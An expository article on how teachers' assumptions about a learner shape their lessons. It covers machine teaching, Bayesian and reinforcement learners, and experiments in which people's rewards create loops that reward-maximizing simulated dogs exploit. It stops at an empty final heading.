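# How teachers' assumptions about a learner shape their teaching, and what this means for AI that learns from people

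## What a teacher has to assume about a learner

Teaching means choosing experiences to give a learner a particular belief or habit. A schoolteacher might pick examples, and a dog owner might decide when to give a treat. Both choices depend on how the teacher expects the experience to affect the learner. This expectation is the teacher's model of the learner, and it includes assumptions about what the learner currently believes, which possibilities it considers and how it changes its mind. Psychologists study these models to understand how people teach one another. Computer scientists study them because many AI systems now learn from people's ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and a system can learn the wrong thing from a lesson that its teacher meant for a different kind of learner.

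*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from statistics in which a teacher wants a learner to find the slope of a straight line through the origin. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the teacher shows a single point on the line, x = 1 and y = 1. A learner that uses ordinary least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to data, computes xy/x² and gets 1. A learner that uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimate towards zero to avoid reading too much into a few data points, computes xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. With λ = 1, it gets 1/2. Only the first learner finds the true slope, although both apply their rules correctly to the same true example.

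A teacher who knows about the shrinkage can compensate by showing the point (1, 2), which lies off the line. The ridge learner then gets a slope of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The best lesson for this learner is, strictly speaking, false, and it would give the least-squares learner a slope of 2.

### The four parts of the teacher's model

A teacher has to assume something about what the learner currently believes. These beliefs change as the learner learns, so the teacher's picture of them goes out of date, especially when someone else has been teaching in the meantime. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated a robot that learns how much each feature of an arrangement matters from pairs of arrangements, one marked as better. Four teachers took turns, and none saw what the others had taught. Teachers with an up-to-date picture of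 the robot's beliefs needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to bring it close to the right answer. Teachers with an outdated picture needed about 1.1, because they spent rounds on things the robot already knew. A robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6, so the outdated picture removed more than a third of the advantage of having a teacher.

The teacher also has to assume a hypothesis space, the set of answers the learner is considering. No amount of evidence will bring a learner to an answer outside it. A closely related assumption is how the learner describes what it sees. Pointing out a moth's antennae does not help a learner that records only the colour of the wings.

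The update rule is how the learner changes its beliefs or behaviour after an experience. The two line-fitting learners differed only in their update rules. Most theory also assumes that the learner applies its rule without mistakes. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops that assumption and looks for lessons that will probably leave an error-prone learner approximately right.

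Finally, the learner may or may not know that someone is teaching it. Most learning algorithms treat their data as if nobody had selected it. Zhu and colleagues show how a learner that knows it is being taught can correct for a teacher's wrong assumption. Suppose the teacher assumes λ = 1 and shows (1, 2), but the learner has λ = 2. If the learner takes the lesson at face value, it gets a slope of 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. If it knows which λ the teacher assumed, it can work out that the teacher meant a slope of 1, replace the lesson with the right one for its own rule, (1, 3), and arrive at 1. This requires an accurate model of the teacher, which is itself a demanding requirement.

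### The cost of a wrong assumption

Write d for a lesson, L for the real learner and L̂ for the learner the teacher imagines. Let U(d, L) stand for the value of the result when L receives d: how close L comes to the target, less whatever the lesson cost in time or effort. The teacher picks the lesson that would be best for the imagined learner:

d̂ = the lesson d that maximizes U(d, L̂)

The real learner is the one that receives it, so

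cost of the wrong assumption = (maximum over d of U(d, L)) − U(d̂, L)

In the line-fitting case, let U be minus the distance between the learner's slope and the true slope. For the learner with λ = 2, the best lesson scores 0 and the lesson chosen for λ = 1 scores −1/3, so the wrong assumption lowers the score by 1/3. A teacher who had never thought about shrinkage and showed (1, 1) would have left the same learner with a slope of 1/3, which scores 2/3 below the best lesson.

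A teacher who plans for an imagined learner never teaches better than one who plans for the real learner, but teaches just as well whenever the same lesson is best for both. A teacher can therefore be badly wrong about a learner and still teach it perfectly well. This makes it harder for researchers to work out what a teacher assumed, since they often have only the teaching to go on.

### Learners that weigh evidence

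To use the formula one needs a precise account of the learner. For a learner that weighs hypotheses against evidence, the usual account is Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here P(h) is the learner's prior, its belief in hypothesis h before seeing the example d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing d if h were true. The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the hypothesis space, and P(h | d) is the learner's belief in h after seeing d.

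Suppose a learner sees someone point to a cat in a room of ten objects and call it a "dax". The learner considers two meanings equally likely: "cat", which fits two of the objects, and "animal", which fits eight. If it thinks the speaker picked an object at random and then labelled it, the chance of picking this cat was 1/10 under either meaning, so the two meanings stay equally likely. If it thinks the speaker picked at random among the daxes, the chance was 1/2 under "cat" and 1/8 under "animal", so the probability it gives "cat" rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8.

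Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) call the two assumptions weak and strong sampling in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. They and others have also built Bayesian models of a teacher who picks the most helpful example, which neither assumption describes. But the dax example already shows why the teacher's model should include the learner's awareness, because the same cat with the same label changes one learner's beliefs a lot and the other's not at all.

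### Learners that respond to reward

Teaching with treats and scoldings needs a different formal framework, reinforcement learning. In this framework, a learner is in a state (a situation), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. The learner's policy is its rule for what to do in each state, and the target policy is the one the teacher wants it to have. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple example, a cartoon dog in a garden of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each tile is a state, and the actions are left and right. The target policy is to go right from every tile, and a human trainer gives the reward with a slider that runs from −1 to 1.

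Some of these dogs ran on Q-learning, a standard algorithm. For each state s and action a it stores a Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward to come if the learner takes that action there. Mostly the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, and now and then it acts at random. When an action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the learner revises one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × (highest Q-value available in s′)]

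The learning rate α, from 0 to 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, also from 0 to 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Now suppose the dog steps right from the third tile to the fourth. Its Q-value for that step is 0, its best Q-value on the fourth tile is 0.8, and α is 0.5. The trainer wants the dog to visit the far tiles first and punishes the step with −0.2. If γ is 0, the new Q-value is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, and the dog becomes less inclined to repeat the step. If γ is 0.9, the new Q-value is 0.5 × (−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.26, and the dog becomes more inclined to repeat the step despite the punishment, because it led to a tile the dog had already learned to value. A trainer who assumes that punishment discourages a step is right only about the dog with a γ of 0, and can't tell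 which dog that is by looking.

### Machine teaching and the teaching dimension

In machine teaching, the teacher knows the learner's update rule and uses it to compute the best way to teach that learner. The basic measure of difficulty is the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that rules out every hypothesis except the target. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where items below the cut-off are negative and items above it are positive. To locate it to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples. If the learner can choose which items to ask about, it needs about 10, because each answer can halve the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, a negative one just below it and a positive one just above.

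Those two examples suffice only if the learner is looking for a cut-off. A learner that also considers bands of positives, with negatives on both sides, cannot tell where the positives end and needs a third example at the top of the range. Teaching dimension measures how hard a target is to teach to a given learner, so a teacher who is wrong about the learner's hypothesis space will miscount the examples needed.

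For reward-driven learners, Chuang and colleagues count steps instead of examples. They measure the fewest steps, on average, that a teacher who sees everything needs to bring the learner to the target policy. For the dog, that number is 11. They prove that it is the same for all Q-learners that start with the same ranking of actions, whatever their learning rate and discount factor. This holds because, if a reward moves an action up or down one learner's ranking, a fully informed teacher can find another reward that does the same for a different learner.

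Real teachers rarely know this much about a learner. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a teacher knows the learner uses ridge regression but does not know λ, no finite set of examples is sure to teach the slope exactly. However, the teacher can estimate λ by asking the learner to predict a new point. Human teachers also have to choose between asking what a student knows and teaching. *Ask or Tell* (2020) models them as unsure of what the student knows and dividing their turns between questions and instructions.

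Some mistakes in a teacher's assumptions about a learner do far more damage than others. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that scores each hypothesis and, whenever the hypothesis misclassifies an example, multiplies its score by 1 − η, where η acts as a learning rate. If the teacher misjudges the starting scores by up to 20 per cent either way, the learner's final error is at most one and a half times what the teacher aimed for. There is no such guarantee if the teacher misjudges the learning rate, and on some tasks the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. In simulated lessons on telling moths from butterflies, teachers who overestimated the learning rate stopped too early, and those who underestimated it gave unnecessary examples. Most of the harm came from stopping at the wrong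 time, so a teacher can avoid much of it by checking the learner's actual progress. The theoretical results describe worst cases for one kind of learner, though Devidze and colleagues cite a similar finding for a quite different one.

### How to infer an assumption that nobody states

Few teachers could write down their model of a learner, so researchers have to infer it. One way is to look at the lessons people choose and ask which imagined learner those lessons would suit. Shafto and colleagues did this with "teaching games", in which the experimenter fixes what the learner could believe and participants choose the examples.

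Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, used a harder task. A learner travels down a network of points with different values but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection. A teacher with a full model of the learner would infer from the path which connections the learner probably doesn't know, and reveal the one that would help most. A teacher making less effort could use a rule of thumb and reveal a connection between two high-value points. Some participants' choices fitted the first strategy, others' fitted the second, and people switched between the two depending on the setting. So there may be no single "human model of the learner", and some teachers may use hardly any model at all.

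The weakness of this method is that the two strategies often pick the same connection. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave the task to twelve language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the careful strategy best described most models' choices. They warn that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that imitates those choices without representing what the learner knows. When people first had to mark connections the learner might not know, they taught better, even after they no longer had to do the marking. The language models also marked sensible connections, but their teaching did not improve, which gives the warning some support. Researchers can help separate the strategies by using networks where the rule of thumb gives bad advice, but this rules out only the shortcuts they have thought of. Brain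 imaging provides evidence beyond the choices themselves. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people while they picked examples for learners.

Another way to study what teachers assume is to give people several artificial learners and see which ones they can teach. Chuang and colleagues reasoned that people would do best with the learner closest to the one they imagine, and people most often succeeded in training the dogs with a discount factor of 0. The dogs' equal teaching dimensions are meant to rule out the possibility that some are simply harder to train, but they do so imperfectly, because the proof allows rewards of any size while the participants' slider stopped at −1 and 1. People could also succeed because a learner tolerates clumsy teaching, even if it doesn't work the way they expected. And the method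 can only rank the learners that the experimenter built, in this case on four tiles. Chuang and colleagues doubt how far the result applies to other environments.

Researchers can also ask people how they would teach. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. After each video they asked how the participants would help, which produced 204 open-ended answers. They argue that live teaching hides people's natural approach behind a "reactive mask", because teachers quickly adapt to whatever the robot gets wrong. Participants wanted to do things a reward slider doesn't allow, such as giving the robot a map of the room, which suggests that they imagined a learner able to take in plain facts. Asking can also reveal mistaken beliefs directly. *Grounding Insight* (2026) reports that observers often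 mistook a learner's exploration for aimlessness or a failure to learn. But people may not teach the way they say they would, and Hilpert's participants could not intervene, so their ideas still need to be tested with a live robot.

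## Rewards and punishments: messages or incentives?

A treat can change a dog's behaviour in two ways. The dog may enjoy the treat and repeat whatever earned it, or it may take the treat as a sign that it did what its owner wanted. An owner who expects the first response is offering an incentive, and one who expects the second is sending a message. The difference often doesn't matter, because the dog will repeat the action either way. But in a task with several steps, a dog that takes treats as messages can learn to finish the task, while a dog that wants more treats can learn from the same treats to put off finishing forever.

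Psychologists have mostly taken the incentive view, which grew out of early experiments on conditioning in animals. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, questioned it with two dog-training experiments. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, extended these to a series of seven. They defined both kinds of learner exactly, found a pattern of feedback that suits one and misleads the other, and tested whether people give it.

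### The two learners

Both papers study evaluative feedback, the reward or punishment that a teacher gives in response to what the learner did. It is a number f between −1 and 1.

A reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect as much of as possible over time. The value it puts on taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = f + γf′ + γ²f″ + …

Here f is the feedback for this action, f′ and f″ are the feedback for the next two steps if the learner maximizes its discounted feedback from then on, and γ is the discount factor. In every state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q. This class includes the Q-learning dogs in the four-tile garden and any other algorithm that ends up maximizing this sum, whether by trial and error or by planning.

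An action-signaling learner treats feedback as a message saying whether the action just taken was correct. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which target policy, written π*, the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π*) is the prior, and each later factor is the likelihood of one piece of feedback if π* were the target. For each action, the learner then adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend it, and takes the action with the highest total.

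In the version that Ho and colleagues used for their experiments, the likelihood of feedback f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong. A reward of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about 2.7, and a reward of 1 multiplies them by about 7.4. A punishment of 0.5 divides the odds by about 2.7, and feedback of 0 does not change them.

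The 2015 paper has a simpler version, the "action-feedback" learner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate feedback. A reward-maximizing learner with a discount factor of 0 does the same. So an experiment can separate the two hypotheses only if the imagined reward-maximizer gives weight to future rewards and the task has more than one step. A lesson such as "press this lever once" looks the same under both hypotheses.

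### A loop that pays

Suppose tile A leads to tile B, and B leads home, where the task ends. The teacher gives 0.5 for the step from A to B, 1 for entering home and 0 for stepping back from B to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dog that goes straight home from A collects

0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

A dog that walks back and forth for ever collects 0.5 on every other step:

0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

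A reward-maximizing dog will therefore never go home. It has found a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns it to where it started with a net gain in reward, so it can collect more reward by repeating the loop than by finishing. The teacher rewarded only correct steps and never praised the dog for turning back.

Whether the dog falls into the loop depends on how far ahead it looks. Looping is worth more than going home when 0.5/(1 − γ²) is greater than 0.5 + γ, which happens once γ exceeds about 0.78. At 0.7, each trip round still brings a net gain, but endless looping is worth only 0.98 and going home is worth 1.2. Ho and colleagues' formal definition therefore counts a loop only if it departs from the target policy and is worth more to the learner than following that policy. They then prove that fixed feedback containing such a loop cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximizing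 learner, because the learner settles on the policy with the highest value from every state, and from at least one state the loop is worth more than the target policy.

A time limit may not help. With four steps, the dog can go round once and then go home for a total reward of 2 before discounting, compared with 1.5 for going straight home.

The teacher can easily fix this in two ways. One is to punish the step back with −0.5, which cuts the value of looping to 0.5/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.26, well below the value of going home. The other is to stop rewarding the step from A to B and reward only entering home, so that looping earns nothing.

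An action-signaling dog needs neither fix. Suppose it starts out thinking going home from B and stepping back are equally likely to be correct. After it enters home once and receives a reward of 1, it gives "go home" a probability of 0.88. It learns nothing about what to do at B from praise for the step from A to B, however often it receives that praise. This dog would do worse if the teacher rewarded it only at the end, because it would get no feedback on the earlier steps.

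So a teacher who thinks the learner is maximizing reward should avoid positive reward cycles, or remove them when the learner starts to exploit them, but a teacher who thinks the learner treats rewards and punishments as signals about which actions are right has no reason to do either.

### Feedback on single steps

The experiments used a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right without entering a garden, which covered the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct path went up the left side and along the top, and took four steps. In Experiment 1a, online participants saw all 24 possible steps between tiles in shuffled order. A different dog took each step, and participants responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

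Ho and colleagues were most interested in a six-step loop in which the dog follows the path for three steps, turns down through two garden tiles and comes out where it began. Someone who rewards correct steps and punishes wrong ones will reward the three steps on the path, punish the two into the garden and reward the dog for leaving it. The 39 participants' feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average. Their average response over all the steps was close to zero, so the positive total was not just due to generosity.

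To test whether a net gain would trap a learner, Ho and colleagues also worked out what a reward-maximizing dog with a discount factor of 0.99 would learn from each person's feedback. The dog ended up in a loop in 38 of 39 cases, and the result was similar at several other discount factors. In a separate count, they avoided assigning numbers to shocks and treats. A loop through the garden counted only if the person had separately said that a dog would prefer that mixture of punishments and rewards to nothing. By this count, 36 of the 39 people had produced at least one positive reward cycle.

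The message hypothesis did not fit everyone, however. When Ho and colleagues grouped participants by their feedback, 15 followed the predicted pattern of rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 did something that neither hypothesis predicts, which the papers call "state training". They rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. The remaining eight fell into small groups. (The 2015 analysis measured similarity differently and put 17 people in each of the large groups. It found only one person whose feedback looked designed for a reward-maximizing learner.)

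State training creates an even simpler loop, because the dog can walk up and down the path and collect praise in both directions. It is also a poor message, because praising steps towards the house and away from it equally doesn't tell an action-signaling learner which to take. The 16 participants who taught this way made up about two-fifths of the sample, and most had understood the task, since 11 of them mentioned the house when they described the goal in their own words. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest, or may have assumed that the dog sees the tiles as two types, path and garden. Either way, their model of the learner was richer than the one in the formula.

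Praise and scolding are already forms of communication, while shocks and treats are standard incentives, so a slider that mixes them might make it unclear whether people use feedback as messages or as incentives. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used one with only verbal feedback, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained at least one positive reward cycle, and the two groups' numerical responses did not differ detectably. People apparently used physical and verbal feedback in much the same way.

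### One dog that improves

Responding to isolated steps from 24 different dogs is an odd way to teach. Perhaps when training a single dog, people reward every correct step at the start, when the dog knows nothing, and phase out the rewards as it improves. By the end, there might be no loop the dog could repeat to collect rewards.

In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days", but the dog was following a script. It got better until day 5, performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8. Nobody noticed that their feedback had no effect, and everyone rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive. They lowered their rewards only slightly as the dog improved. The reward for the loop on day 8 still averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 people.

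In Experiment 2b, 41 people had a longer run, with seven perfect days before the dog walked the loop on day 12. By then the loop earned an average of 0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from zero. The correct steps along the path still earned about 0.43 each.

People were also good at judging how much the dog knew. They rated its ability after each day, and in the two experiments these ratings had average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with its true chance of acting correctly. People were much worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.44 and 0.49). So a teacher can accurately judge what a learner currently knows even if the teacher is wrong about how it learns.

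### Dogs and children that really learn

The dog followed a script, so it never exploited anyone's rewards. In Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c, the learners did respond to feedback. Each experiment divided 180 people among six learning algorithms.

Four of the algorithms maximized reward. Two were "model-free" and learned the value of each step by trial and error, using a version of Q-learning. The other two were "model-based". They had a map of the tiles, recorded what each step had earned and replanned after every response. Within each type, one learner started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones, which made the optimistic learner try unfamiliar steps before settling on a route.

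The last two algorithms were action-signaling. One initially treated all 2,592 possible policies (every combination of one action per tile) as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were worth −1, 0 or 1.

Before involving people, Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers to check that all six algorithms could learn the task in the time available. One simulated teacher gave incentives, with a large reward for reaching the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six algorithms learned the task from it. Another teacher sent messages, rewarding each correct step and punishing the rest, and this worked well mainly for the action-signaling learners. A human teacher could therefore have succeeded with any of the six by using incentives.

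The human teachers gave feedback over ten days of up to ten steps each. In Experiment 3a, the learners were dogs that acted at random a fifth of the time, which helps a learner explore but may make its behavior harder to interpret. In 3b, the dogs always took the action they currently rated best. In 3c, the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. In this version, feedback ranged from harsh scolding to high praise.

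In all three experiments, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but reliably taught the whole task only to the action-signaling learners. The reward-maximizing learners tended to walk to the tile before the house and turn back. In the two experiments with dogs, people had the least success teaching the algorithms that were best at maximizing reward. Model-based dogs did worse than model-free ones, and optimistic dogs did worse than neutral ones. When a weaker reward-maximizer reached the house, it was often because it had stuck with the first rewarded route it found and never discovered the loop.

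People could see this happening and change their approach, but they did not cut the rewards that the learners were exploiting. Rewards for correct steps along the path fell slightly over the ten days, but no faster for reward-maximizing learners than for action-signaling ones. In 3a, people gave slightly larger rewards to the model-based dogs, which were best able to exploit them. In 3b, they gave reward-maximizing dogs more for the steps closest to the house, which increased the reward the dogs could collect by looping there.

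### Do the loops show that people are communicating?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments as messages. The experiments clearly show that people's feedback suits a learner that interprets it as a message, but a teacher might give the same feedback for other reasons.

Perhaps people do think of rewards as incentives but fail to foresee the loop. To spot it in Experiment 1a, they had to connect six steps scattered among 24 trials with different dogs. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles by mistake. Those people are trying to design incentives, so we can't tell from a loop alone what a teacher had in mind.

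Experiment 3 answers part of this objection, because trainers can see the dog walking the loop and don't need to foresee it. But they still have to work out why it keeps turning back. A trainer who sees it hesitate at the door may conclude that it has forgotten the last step or hasn't quite understood, and praise the correct steps more warmly. The slightly larger rewards in 3a and 3b fit that explanation, but they also fit the message hypothesis, on which a confused learner needs a clearer message. The experiments show that people don't diagnose the problem as one of incentives. They cannot show whether people lack a model of the learner as responding to incentives, or have one but cannot reason it through in a hundred steps.

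People may instead imagine a dog that wants rewards but ignores the future. Such a dog has no reason to go in loops and learns well from praise for each correct step. To test this, Ho and colleagues asked the participants in Experiment 1a whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback, each starting with punishment, to no feedback.

| Sequence | Prefers nothing | No preference | Prefers the sequence |
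|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scoldings, then 2 praises | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 scoldings, then 4 praises | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| 1 shock, then 1 biscuit | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 shock, then 2 biscuits | 10 | 2 | 27 |
| 1 shock, then 2 praises | 20 | 3 | 16 |

A dog that considered only immediate reward would refuse all of these. But 35 of 39 people thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, so most people do not think that dogs consider only immediate reward. A simple message-sender would give those same six responses on the six-step loop.

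People may still have assumed that the dog was short-sighted. The question was about what a dog would like, but the loop depends on how a dog learns. Someone could believe that a dog enjoys four praises enough to make up for two scoldings and also believe that each praise strengthens only the step just before it. Such a dog would never learn to go through the garden to reach the praise on the other side, because it would not connect the two. Chuang and colleagues later found that people had most success with Q-learners whose discount factor was 0, which fits this explanation and the message hypothesis equally well.

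The shrinking rewards in Experiment 2 are easier to explain if rewards are messages. A dog that already knows the route doesn't need to be told about every step, while a short-sighted dog that works for treats should keep getting them. But a teacher who was slowly correcting an over-generous set of incentives would also lower the rewards. Ho and colleagues reply that such a teacher could correct them much faster by cutting rewards sharply or punishing the detour harder. They tested only one loop on the final day, so others may have remained even in 2b. Some people may also have been following the usual advice to wean an animal off treats, or may just have lost interest. As the 2015 paper acknowledges, the simple formula for the message hypothesis doesn't predict shrinking rewards either, because it ignores what the learner already knows.

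Both hypotheses can be partly true. A treat makes a good sign of approval because dogs like treats, and few people would expect to teach a dog by giving it a shock for every correct step. Ho and colleagues accept that people may mix the two strategies in many settings, and all seven experiments used the same nine-tile layout, chosen because it distinguishes the strategies. Whatever people believe about their feedback, a machine that adds up their rewards over a long future is likely to find loops they never meant to create, which is one reason some designers have built learners that treat feedback as a message.

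### Punishments that do no harm

Loops cannot easily distinguish a learner that reads feedback as messages from a short-sighted one that wants rewards, because both respond to the latest feedback. A punishment that causes the learner no loss can distinguish them. A reward-seeking learner has no reason to change in response, however short-sighted it is, but a learner that reads feedback as messages can still take the punishment as a sign that it did something wrong.

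In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) asked what people expect from punishments in scenarios such as one where someone keeps eating a coworker's lunch. People expected harmless punishments that clearly expressed disapproval to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless ones. In further experiments, people looked for the message in a punishment and expected someone to learn less when that message was hard to work out.

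These results are difficult to explain if people see punishment purely as a disincentive. But they show only what people expect, not whether a symbolic punishment would stop a lunch thief. The scenarios also involve adults punishing other adults who share their language and norms. Someone might expect a colleague to understand a punishment as a message but expect a puppy just to seek treats, so the dog experiments remain the better evidence about learners with less understanding.

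*Costliness and Social Context Shape Punishment and Partner Rejection Decisions* (Szanton, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports a related preference for mild punishment. Across three studies, 543 people imagined a partner who wasn't doing their share of the work, such as an attorney who would not prepare for court after hours, and decided whether to give the partner a demerit that carried a fine. They were more willing to give the demerit when the fine was smaller. Someone who only wanted to deter would have some reason to prefer the larger fine. But not working in one's free time is a minor fault at most, and participants may have thought a fine of more than $10,000 unfair whatever it was for.

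People also punish when the punishment cannot send a message. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014) reports money games in which people paid to punish partners who had treated them or someone else unfairly, even when the partner would never find out. They punished more often and more heavily when the partner would find out, although a given punishment took the same amount of money from the partner either way. People therefore seem to value sending the message as well as making the offender worse off. Some of the extra punishment may also have been spite, since it hurts to learn that one has been punished.

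### When the learner reads the message differently

If people use rewards and punishments to send messages, they rely on learners to interpret them as messages. Ho and colleagues think that children and dogs probably do. Both are good at pursuing rewards, yet people evidently manage to train them. That would be surprising if people's feedback were as exploitable as it was in the experiments and real learners exploited it. This argument is indirect, because the experiments didn't test real children or dogs, and parents and dog owners also use other methods, such as holding learners by the hand, putting up fences and explaining.

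There is more direct evidence that human learners may read more into feedback than whether an action was correct. Ho and colleagues cite the "praise/criticism paradox", which the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer described in the 1980s and 1990s. People who believed that a teacher did not know their ability took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. When they believed the teacher did know it, the effect reversed. A natural explanation is that praise from someone who knows what you can do suggests that they expected less of you. The action-signaling formula leaves this out because its learner uses feedback only to infer whether the action was correct. Ho and colleagues suggest extending it so that feedback also depends on what the teacher believes about the learner's competence.

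The formula also assumes that the teacher acts in good faith. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a Bayesian model without that assumption. In their model, an observer thinks of an authority as weighing what it stands to gain or lose, its attitude to the person it might punish, and how well the punishment fits the offence. When the observer sees a punishment, it revises its beliefs about the authority's motives and about how wrong the act was at the same time.

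In their first study, 358 people read about unfamiliar acts in invented societies, where an authority could respond with a harsh punishment, a mild one or none. When people read that the authority cared about justice, punishment made them think the act was more wrong, and harsh punishment did so more than mild. When they read that the authority did not particularly care about justice, punishment did little to change how wrong they thought the act was. Punishment also changed people's view of the act much less if they already believed it was harmless. They instead concluded that the authority was biased against the person it had punished and cared less about justice.

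A teacher who uses punishment as a message makes assumptions about how the learner treats feedback and what the learner thinks of the teacher. One child might take a scolding to mean that drawing on the wall is wrong, while another might take the same scolding to mean that their father is in a bad mood.

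## Which learning rules people can teach

In the path-following experiments, people did better with learners that treated feedback as a message than with learners that tried to maximize it. But all the reward-maximizers there gave weight to future rewards. Chuang and colleagues added learners that give future rewards less weight, or none, and asked people to train them in the four-tile garden. They reported the results in a 2021 conference paper and in a larger preprint, posted in 2020 and last revised in 2023. The two versions share many participants, but their conclusions differ on whether it matters how quickly a learner updates.

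### A dog that starts at the door

Teaching the dog to go right from every tile is difficult because it starts on the tile next to the door and returns to that tile each time it goes home. If a trainer praises the first step home, the dog learns the correct move for that tile, but it then keeps going home and rarely visits the other three tiles, which makes the correct moves there harder to teach.

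So the trainer usually has to start by teaching the dog to go the wrong way. They reward steps to the left, or punish steps home, until the dog reaches the far end of the garden. There they teach it to go right, then reverse its leftward habit one tile at a time on the way back. Chuang and colleagues compare this to a father teaching his daughter to forage. He can stop at the first bush if he only wants her to eat some berries, but to teach her to forage he has to encourage her to leave a good bush and look for another.

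A "brain scanner" above the garden showed participants how much the dog valued each step and what it planned to do on each tile. A tile's plan turned green when it was correct. The dog made one move in ten at random, and on those moves a squirrel appeared in the direction the dog was about to run, so that participants would not mistake the move for a choice. After each step, participants used the slider or pressed a button to do nothing. Training succeeded when all four plans were green and failed if that took more than 40 steps. Each participant trained three dogs that all learned in the same way.

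### What an ideal teacher could do

Chuang and colleagues proved that Q-learners with the same initial ranking of actions are equally hard to teach. Their theorem also covers action-signaling learners. It applies to an ideal teacher, who sees everything and can give feedback of any size.

The proof relies on this teacher's power to change a learner's ranking of actions. Suppose a Q-learner in state s has just taken action a, which led to state s′, and the teacher wants it to prefer the alternative b. From the Q-learning formula, the feedback r has to satisfy

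r < [Q(s, b) − (1 − α) Q(s, a)]/α − γ × (highest Q-value available in s′)

A large enough punishment can always move an action to the bottom of the learner's ranking, and a large enough reward can move it to the top. The action-signaling learner in this study multiplies its belief in the action it has just taken by e^(κf), where f is the feedback and κ is its learning rate, and then rescales its beliefs to add up to 1. The right feedback can also move the action to any place in this learner's ranking.

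Suppose two teachers have different dogs, and the first teacher follows the best possible strategy for her dog. The second teacher matches the effect of each of her responses. When her reward makes "left" her dog's favourite action on a tile, he gives whatever reward makes "left" his dog's favourite on that tile. Apart from random moves, a dog's behaviour depends only on which action it ranks first. So if both dogs make the same random moves at the same times, they take the same steps and finish together. The second dog is therefore no harder to teach than the first, and the same argument with the dogs swapped shows that it is no easier.

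The average of 11 steps for the garden comes from a program that Chuang and colleagues trained to teach a simulated dog. Its best strategy succeeded in all 1,000 runs. This shows that 11 steps are enough on average, but a better strategy might exist. Much of the effort goes into moving the dog around. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, analyse several kinds of ideal teacher, including one who can put the learner in any state. By their formula, such a teacher would need only four steps in this garden, one for each tile.

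The conference paper adds that the ideal teacher does not need to know the dog's learning rate, discount factor or even update rule. That seems to conflict with the formula above, which contains both α and γ, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the teacher knows the rule. A teacher could do without this knowledge by testing rewards on a display that previews their effects, and some participants had such a display.

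### How people did

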